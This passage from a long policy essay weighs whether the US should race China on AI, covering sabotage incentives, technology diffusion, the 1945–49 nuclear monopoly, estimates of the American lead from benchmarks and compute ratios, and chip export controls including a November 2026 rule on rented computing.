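The temptation to sabotage a rival's project depends on how strongly the threatened country believes premise A. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese leaders rate American dominance as a loss of 100 and the retaliation they would suffer for sabotage as a loss of 10, and that sabotage works half the time. If they think America has a 30 per cent chance of gaining dominance, their expected loss is 30 if they wait and 15 + 10 = 25 if they sabotage the American project, so they would sabotage it. At a 10 per cent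 chance, their expected loss is 10 if they wait and 5 + 10 = 15 if they sabotage it, so they would wait. American officials who announce that the winner takes everything therefore give Beijing a reason to sabotage the American project, whether or not the claim is true. The same reasoning applies to Americans who fear a Chinese project.

Secrecy can leave a rival less time to sabotage a breakthrough, but it may also lead the rival to attack on a mistaken guess. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated how fast the company was accelerating. If a published safety report can mislead its readers, foreign intelligence services that see only part of the evidence can also overestimate or underestimate a company's progress.

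All this is a reason for America not to race, but it is also a reason to fear a Chinese lead less. If a technological advantage is hard to turn into control over a nuclear-armed superpower, China would find it hard too. Someone who thinks that losing the lead would be fatal, but that America could never use its own lead to dominate China, needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the party would accept more bloodshed than an American government would, but it would still need the means to dominate America.

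### Whether power follows diffusion

Bostrom's kind of advantage comes from inventing a technology first. On a rival view, power comes mainly from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across the economy, the government and the armed forces. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, its best-known defender, sets it out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite his argument that wide use usually brings greater returns than increasingly small gains in performance. They say a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and banks, and that the benefit depends on how thoroughly people build it into their work.

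Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in this respect. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with another 27 under construction. Only 40 per cent of American and European firms have made AI part of their work, and many of those see little benefit, but Klaassen and McDonald give no comparable figure for Chinese firms. The robots and ports show that China is good at automation, but not necessarily that it will gain more from frontier models, because robots and port cranes depended on specialised software long before chatbots existed.

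Their view implies that a safety rule might slow invention while speeding up adoption. They report a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in America and other Western democracies, and they argue that independent testing would persuade more Westerners to use it. This is plausible, but they give no example of testing rules increasing the use of AI, and they themselves attribute much of Chinese trust to decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives.

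Colin Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the competition into contests to build the best models, control compute, spread technology and standards abroad, and put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. Success in one does not automatically bring success in the others. Kahl thinks the most plausible outcome is a lopsided balance in which America leads in advanced AI services, while China leads in physical uses and spreads slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world. He already considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models marginal for everyday tasks such as translation or routine code.

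Competitors can also catch up by copying a leader's inventions. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the first of its models to work through a problem at length before answering, it revealed little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson, who give this example, acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. Arbel and Tokson also think an early leader would struggle to keep its customers, because people switch easily between models based on cost and convenience.

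The diffusion view is persuasive for the milder kinds of dominance, influence and primacy. Influence depends heavily on price and availability, and China can gain it while its models remain second best. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) expects cheap authoritarian AI to outsell slightly more sophisticated American products if Washington relies on technical superiority alone. Primacy depends on production, which needs widespread use of AI. If progress stays roughly steady, a lead of a few months at the frontier would add little to either.

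Some uses of AI need very little diffusion. An intelligence agency could run a superior hacking model in a single data centre with a small staff, whereas a hospital system has to retrain thousands of people and connect AI to its records. Klaassen and McDonald concede that tiny differences in speed may be decisive in some military domains. Six months would be plenty of time to exploit serious flaws in the software of foreign power grids or weapons.

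Such an advantage may not last, because defenders repair flaws once they discover them and the rival's own models may soon find the same ones. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable a nuclear deterrent, because many of the American, Russian and Chinese systems are not networked and resist cyberattacks. Most other military uses of AI require diffusion. An army has to buy drones, train people to use them and change its tactics, and the PLA's small, short-term purchases suggest that it is still experimenting. A country with a lead in cyber capability could therefore do great harm in a crisis without gaining permanent control.

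Recursive self-improvement is a bigger problem for the diffusion view. It does not depend on adoption outside the laboratory, and METR found the acceleration at a single company, in models that customers could not yet use. Historical evidence about electricity or machine tools cannot rule it out, because those technologies did not do the research that improved them. If self-improvement became self-sustaining and the gains extended well beyond narrow tasks, the leader might be able to design better weapons and factories before its rival had finished adopting the previous generation. But building them would still take materials, machines and time, and China is very good at manufacturing.

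### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Drexel writes that many of the bomb's developers expected a lasting strategic advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years. It lasted far longer than the present American lead in AI has, and it did not bring dominance. In 1948, Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal.

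Much of this history supports the sceptics. Spies inside the Manhattan Project passed bomb designs to Moscow, and Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb would work. At first, the bomb also gave America less power than critics feared, because the country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and needed years to build a large arsenal. Drexel thinks skilful nuclear diplomacy later did more to win the Cold War than the brief monopoly had.

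The atomic bomb is a much weaker comparison for recursive self-improvement. A bomb does not help anyone design the next one, so the American programme did not speed up merely because it was ahead. America's four-year monopoly also does not show that a monopoly can never become permanent. America could have tried to prolong it by bombing Soviet laboratories and reactors, which would have meant another major war, but chose not to. A less scrupulous leader might have chosen differently. Drexel doubts that dominance would last, but calls the Manhattan Project indispensable because an adversary getting the bomb first would have been catastrophic.

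That gives Americans a good reason to worry about even a temporary Chinese lead. But America today has thousands of nuclear weapons, some on submarines at sea, whereas the Soviet Union had none to retaliate with in 1945. To gain permanent control, China would need AI that could find and disable nearly all of America's weapons, or protect Chinese cities from those that survived, before America developed a defence of its own.

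## How far ahead the United States is, and how large a lead would be enough

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of web coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. Three months later Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said it might grow to nine months. People measure the lead in different ways, some of them poor, and it probably did not vanish and come back in four months.

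### Looking backward and looking forward

The usual measure of the American lead is the backward-looking gap, which is the time since American models were only as good as the best Chinese model is now. By this measure, CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Digital Today reports that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

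Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has calculated how far Chinese models trailed American ones on every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index that day and counts back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

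The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American frontier. It equals the backward-looking gap if both countries advance at the same steady speed, but otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose America gains two points a month on some benchmark, China gains one, and China is six points behind. America had China's present score three months ago, but China will need six months to reach America's present score. Anyone deciding whether America can safely slow down would want to know the forward-looking gap, but it is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, staff and how much AI will speed up research.

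The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both gaps for Kimi K3. On Epoch's index, the model fell between two American models from February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. If Chinese models continue their recent trend, they will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a forward-looking gap of 11 months, or nearly nine if the fastest Chinese developers keep up their own pace. These figures count from the launch of Mythos Preview. Counting from July instead would give less than eight months, even on the slower trend. The scores for Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview were also estimates, because Epoch had not yet published either.

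### Why a gap in points is not a gap in time

According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the same lead as 39 points.

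These look like scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A percentage lead in these scores means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the American lead would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models. The difference in points is meaningful, because a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one that people will prefer the higher-scoring model. With a 39-point lead, they would choose the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

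Seven months later the difference was almost the same. In the mid-October ranking in ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 1,525 points and Kimi K3 is the best Chinese model with 1,488, a difference of about 2.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February, has 1,504, so the best Chinese model still trails an American model that is more than eight months old. It would be accurate to report the gap from this table as either 2.5 per cent or eight months. Neither figure should carry much weight, because Arena's voters barely distinguish one generation from the next. The much newer Claude Opus 5.5 is only three points above Opus 4.6.

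Benchmarks with a maximum score cause a different problem, because the leader has less room to pull away as scores approach the maximum. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk to 3 per cent from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's.

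Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines tests of economically useful work into a single index. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, each scored 60 on it, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. In late November Ahmed found Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The August scores come from an older version of the index, which may explain why Moonshot's newer model scored 13 points lower than Kimi K3. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that an earlier revision cut the top score from 73 to 50. The change in the American lead from 3 points to 18 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the lead grew. Part of the increase may be real, and harder tests may also have exposed a difference that the old ones were too easy to show.

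Converting points into months can mislead even on Epoch AI's index, which is better suited to comparisons over time. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In its table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, so at that rate Moonshot was nearly seven months behind. But the first American model to score clearly higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, only five months earlier. Scores jump when companies release models, and an average rate smooths out those jumps.

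### The estimates and why they differ

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

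| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | Scores of the two leading models | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models, Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
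| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | Chinese open models and the frontier, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier, Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model, LiveBench | 3 per cent |
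| Ahmed | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis index | 65 points to 47 |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods. Epoch's seven-month figure is an average over three years, including the long wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, while its four-month figure covers only the first part of 2026. The estimates also compare slightly different groups of models. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones do not, so comparing open and closed models is almost the same as comparing the two countries, except that it leaves out the few closed Chinese models.

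The choice of tests matters more. On the day after its announcement, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index but only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis one. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test statistically, while Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its weight to work by AI agents and short coding problems. Developers can train hard for tasks like these. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying training data for whichever benchmarks a company is behind on as standard industry practice, and suggests that GLM-5.3 is a narrower model than its American rivals. None of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose for its announcement covered cyber dangers, biological dangers or serious mathematics. When Epoch ran its own difficult mathematics test, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

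Independent testers have less evidence than readers might assume from their charts. CAISI based its first estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks, and warned that the margin of error was wide. The Decoder notes that the result still falls within the British institute's range, and that Chinese models are improving but remain behind.

All these figures compare released models, so they probably understate the American lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, by 24 February 2026, but the company didn't launch Fable 5, which has about the same estimated capability, until June. If a developer waits three and a half months to release a finished model, these comparisons understate its progress by that much relative to a developer that releases immediately. scaling01 argues that American companies were holding back their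 best models in July because of legal uncertainty and the danger of misuse, and that their longer safety tests could add another month to the true gap. If American companies delay releases for safety, China will seem to catch up even when American research has not slowed.

But Chinese developers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Nobody outside the companies in either country knows how far ahead their unreleased models are.

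Judging by the evidence from late 2026, released American models are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. Sullivan gives a similar figure, and Ahmed cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The lead in unreleased models is probably somewhat longer. A year-long American halt could erase either lead if China kept its pace, but a delay of a few weeks could not.

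### How large a lead would be enough

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects working at full speed will pass them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", so that democracies can slow down more.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, replied in December 2026 that no lead ever seems large enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that America should tighten its controls and get further ahead, and would then be more comfortable with pacing. None had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian argues that benchmarks have consistently shown China behind, but people set them aside because they fear that China has some other advantage the benchmarks don't measure. The argument that America should get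 ahead first can then be used to oppose regulation indefinitely.

David Sacks and Sullivan, two American officials, weigh speed against safety differently, and their estimates of the lead don't explain why. In June Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and after Kimi K3 he argued that America could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation. Sullivan's estimate is no larger, yet he thinks that staying ahead should not mean compromising safety. Lobbying may be part of the explanation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

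Qian's criticism applies less to Amodei than to the people in Washington. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead of any size allows some slowing, and a larger lead allows more. But he calls for a lead "as large as possible" without saying when using it to slow down should take priority over widening it.

### Six advantages that people credit to China

Qian lists six factors that people say offset the American lead. Talent, electricity and data are supposed to help China build better models. Commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and diffusion are supposed to help it gain more from the models it has.

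Some argue that China's talent could close the gap, because China trains huge numbers of engineers and prominent researchers are returning from America. Qian answers that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much, have fewer chips for experiments, and are much smaller; DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they don't cover young researchers who never left China. Between 2021 and 2024, according to Business Today, China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 to 41 while America's fell from 64 to 46. China's talent may well matter over a decade, but it is much less likely to close the gap during the slowdown of a few months that Qian has in mind.

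China also generates about twice as much electricity as America. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that America generates more per person. The per-person figure is irrelevant, since a data centre doesn't draw on anyone's individual share. Qian argues more convincingly that power is useless for AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. IBTimes UK's *'China Will Never Produce An Elon Musk'* similarly quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that America is ahead in models, chips and computing infrastructure, and China in energy.

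Surveillance of 1.4 billion citizens gives Chinese developers less useful training data than people often assume. Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns from vast amounts of general text. Companies in both countries rely largely on the same internet for this, and only about 1.1 per cent of it is in Chinese. Much Chinese material is also inside apps whose owners do not share it with competitors. In the second stage, post-training, developers improve the model with specialised examples and practice tasks. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026. Footage from street cameras is of little use for teaching a model to write software, and Chinese developers still buy specialised training data. Surveillance data may help with surveillance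 itself, which is separate from building frontier models.

Leading Chinese developers seem to share Qian's view of the next few years. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Speakers there blamed a shortage of computing power, since America's infrastructure is ten to a hundred times larger. But Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in that time. They all spoke before Kimi K3, and executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

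Commercialisation is the weakest of the six. Bloomberg Intelligence expects Chinese AI to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing in a price war. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, which leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending. Chinese companies can still raise money. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

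China has an advantage in open-weight models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds that users around the world, including Americans, are increasingly adopting Chinese ones. A 2025 CAISI report found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security, but that global use of Chinese models was rising rapidly. Graham Webster, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, suggests that each country leads for some users. A company that needs the very best answers will choose an American model. One that wants to run a strong model on its own computers, without asking the developer's permission, may find that only a Chinese model meets its needs, and racing to build a better closed model does not help that company.

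China's advantage in diffusion, or putting AI to wide use, is harder to dismiss. The previous section described its strength in robots and automated ports. According to research from Harvard Kennedy School, wide use of AI in the physical world comes from things the best chatbot cannot supply, such as local governments that promote it, state investors, and manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor. China would therefore have this advantage whether American companies held back at the frontier or raced. Hawks can reply that if China is ahead in factories, the frontier is the only place where America makes up for it, so losing that lead would hurt even more. That argument is reasonable if dominance means primacy, but it is a poor reason to oppose a safety rule that delays American companies by a few weeks.

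### The case for a wide margin

Even if all six worries are exaggerated, one sensible reason to want a larger lead than a particular restraint would use up is that nobody knows how long the lead is. Suppose, as an invented example, that it is equally likely to be any length from four to nine months, and that China keeps its pace. A rule that delays American companies by one month would never use up the lead. A six-month halt would have a 40 per cent chance of doing so, and extending the lead by three months beforehand would remove that risk. Uncertainty is therefore a strong reason to build a wide margin before a long halt, but hardly a reason to oppose modest rules.

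A Chinese laboratory could also make a sudden advance, or already have one that it has not announced. Americans would then discover that they had slowed down too much only after it was too late to catch up. This risk is harder to put a number on, and it is probably the hawks' best point. But no measured lead can settle a fear of what might be hidden in China, which is Qian's complaint. Hawks can answer it by saying in advance what size of lead, and what evidence for it, would satisfy them.

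Their remaining argument is that progress is speeding up. scaling01 writes that the length of software task AI can complete, measured by how long people take over it, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month lead means handling tasks nearly three times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long, and falling six months behind would be correspondingly worse for the United States. But a three-month lead would then give the same advantage that a six-month lead gives now. So acceleration makes misjudging the lead more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the lead needs to be more months long.

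People disagree about how soon such an acceleration might come. In a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch did not think the AI companies' own figures were strong evidence that AI progress was about to become self-sustaining, though he considered the possibility serious enough to track. METR's later findings at Anthropic make the hawks' concern more pressing.

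How America widens its lead also matters. Qian notes that people who favour a larger lead propose to get it partly by pushing American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. That would speed up the development that pacing is meant to slow, so that it can be slowed safely later. Slowing China down with export controls avoids this contradiction, provided the controls work.

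## Chips and export controls

Export controls can slow China down because the few companies that can make the best AI chips, or the machines that produce them, are all in America or countries friendly to it.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make processors designed by American companies, above all Nvidia. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor working. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the HBM market. The finished chips go into servers, and data centres link thousands of servers to train a single model.

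China has companies at most of these stages. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures processors and CXMT makes memory. But the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's best machines to China since the first Trump administration, and American rules have banned sales of HBM since December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on AI. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC relies on older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire says Huawei has probably stalled at the 7-nanometre generation of chips. Each newer generation fits more transistors into the same space, so Nvidia's chips keep improving in a way that Huawei's cannot.

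The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, estimates in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that America and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced processors as China in 2025, after adjusting for quality. Only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's AI chips were usable, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's, and including those losses raises the advantage to 170-fold or more. China made almost no HBM that year. CXMT has since begun producing a type of HBM that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

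A country with weaker chips can compensate by using more of them. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), calculates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Using that many chips takes more electricity, which China has, and more difficult engineering. The factories that make the chips also already produce too few.

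Most Chinese AI still runs on American chips. Shortly before Washington tightened its export controls in November 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It expected American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

### How compute becomes months

IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP thinks this advantage alone should give America a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. In general,

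lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R,

where R is American compute divided by Chinese compute, and log₂ R is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to R.

Doublings matter because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Developers also find methods that get more out of each chip, which has the same effect as adding chips. Suppose chips and methods together double a developer's effective compute every 3.25 months (growth of about 13-fold a year). Another developer with the same methods but a sixteenth of the chips would then reach each level four doublings later, which gives the figure of 13 months.

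In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a simpler rule that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. IFP's rate gives nearly 11 months for the same advantage, close to the low end of his range. A given advantage in chips is worth more time when the frontier moves slowly, and the two-year figure implies that effective compute grows only about threefold a year, with each doubling worth about seven months.

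In every version, the lead depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute, not their total. If America had 16 million chips and China had 1 million (invented figures), the formula would give a lead of 13 months. The lead would stay the same if both countries doubled their supply, but if each got another million chips, the ratio would fall to 8.5 and the lead to about 10 months.

The formula assumes that both sides know the same methods, use similar shares of their compute to develop new models, and will keep gaining from extra compute as they have in the past. It also leaves out copying through distillation, which IFP says is why the measured lead is about six months rather than 13.

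Nobody knows the ratio precisely either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates from April 2026 that both put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. The people who made them were confident only that the true figure was within a factor of ten. If China had twice as much compute as estimated, the formula would give a lead 3.25 months shorter.

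The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 America had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. The formula converts that five-to-one ratio to about 7.5 months. But these are national totals, and each country divides its chips among many companies. The forecasters imagined China pooling most of its share in one national project with 10 per cent of the world's compute, while the largest American company had 15 to 20 per cent. The ratio would then be between 1.5 and 2, which converts to only two or three months.

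America could pool its chips too, though that would concentrate power, as critics of a single government project fear. China's leading developers were still competing with one another for chips in late 2026, and most of them are small by American standards. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 was more than ten times the combined spending of MiniMax and Zhipu, two of China's best-known start-ups.

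Heim points out that China can put enough chips into one important project to produce a competitive model. This is possible because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The chip shortage then means fewer experiments, fewer companies at the frontier and fewer users served. So chip controls probably limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model. They may do less to hold back its factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns that open models need less computing power to run, so Chinese manufacturers can keep collecting industrial data without the newest chips.

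### Four years of controls and leaks

The technical limits in the October 2022 controls still allowed Nvidia to sell China slightly modified chips, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous. A larger leak came through TSMC, which made about 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for a Chinese company that was secretly buying them for Huawei. Heim estimates that these dies are equivalent to about a million H100s, more than a third of what ChinaTalk's contributors later thought China had in total. Chinese companies also built up large stocks of foreign HBM because news of the December 2024 ban had got out in July.

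In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled sales of AI chips around the world. The Trump administration abandoned it that spring and put nothing in its place, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

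In December 2025 Trump decided to let China buy the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. Older chips are still valuable. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that developers have used past generations of chips for frontier training for about four years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that quantity would matter most, and cited an IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without a limit. Sales on that scale would have cut America's advantage in installed compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold.

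Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, but few seem to have reached them. Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect domestic chipmakers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that many H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong, and that Nvidia said in November 2026 it was no longer shipping them. In this case Beijing did more than Washington to keep American chips out of China.

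Chinese companies found other ways to get computing power. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, usually sold for gaming and design, which fell just inside the legal limits. IFP estimates that smugglers supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, and one group relabelled its Nvidia chips with an invented brand. Enforcement can make a difference. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

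Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them and, until recently, apparently legal. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). BIS could have prevented this by attaching conditions to chip exports but did not, probably because officials didn't yet see renting as an urgent threat. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there and fly home with it. They carried the training data because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

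### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against this practice.

Chip suppliers now need a licence to sell to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains. They also need one to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

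The rule has weaknesses. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as the ones that choose TikTok videos, and officials would find it hard to check what a customer is running. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

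ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could affect a fifth of China's total computing power, while Hutong Research puts the share at about 30 per cent (in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*). ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that China can use for the most advanced models, because rented clusters are larger than most domestic ones. For every tenth of the rented supply that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects the growth of China's frontier compute to be a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop roughly half of that supply to cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title.

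A delay in chips can cause a shorter delay in capability. Suppose China's supply of compute normally doubles every ten months (an invented figure), and it loses a third of its compute. Recovering the lost compute would take about six months. But its developers would keep learning better methods in the meantime, so by the formula above, their capability would be set back only about two months.

Some companies will lose much more than the average. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cites people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. If Moonshot loses all of its overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November.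 The model had already fallen behind that schedule before the chip rule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The rule could now delay it further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Larger companies have stockpiled chips but also expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". Much of the rule's effect depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain now that Huang is back at Nvidia.

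### What selling more chips would do

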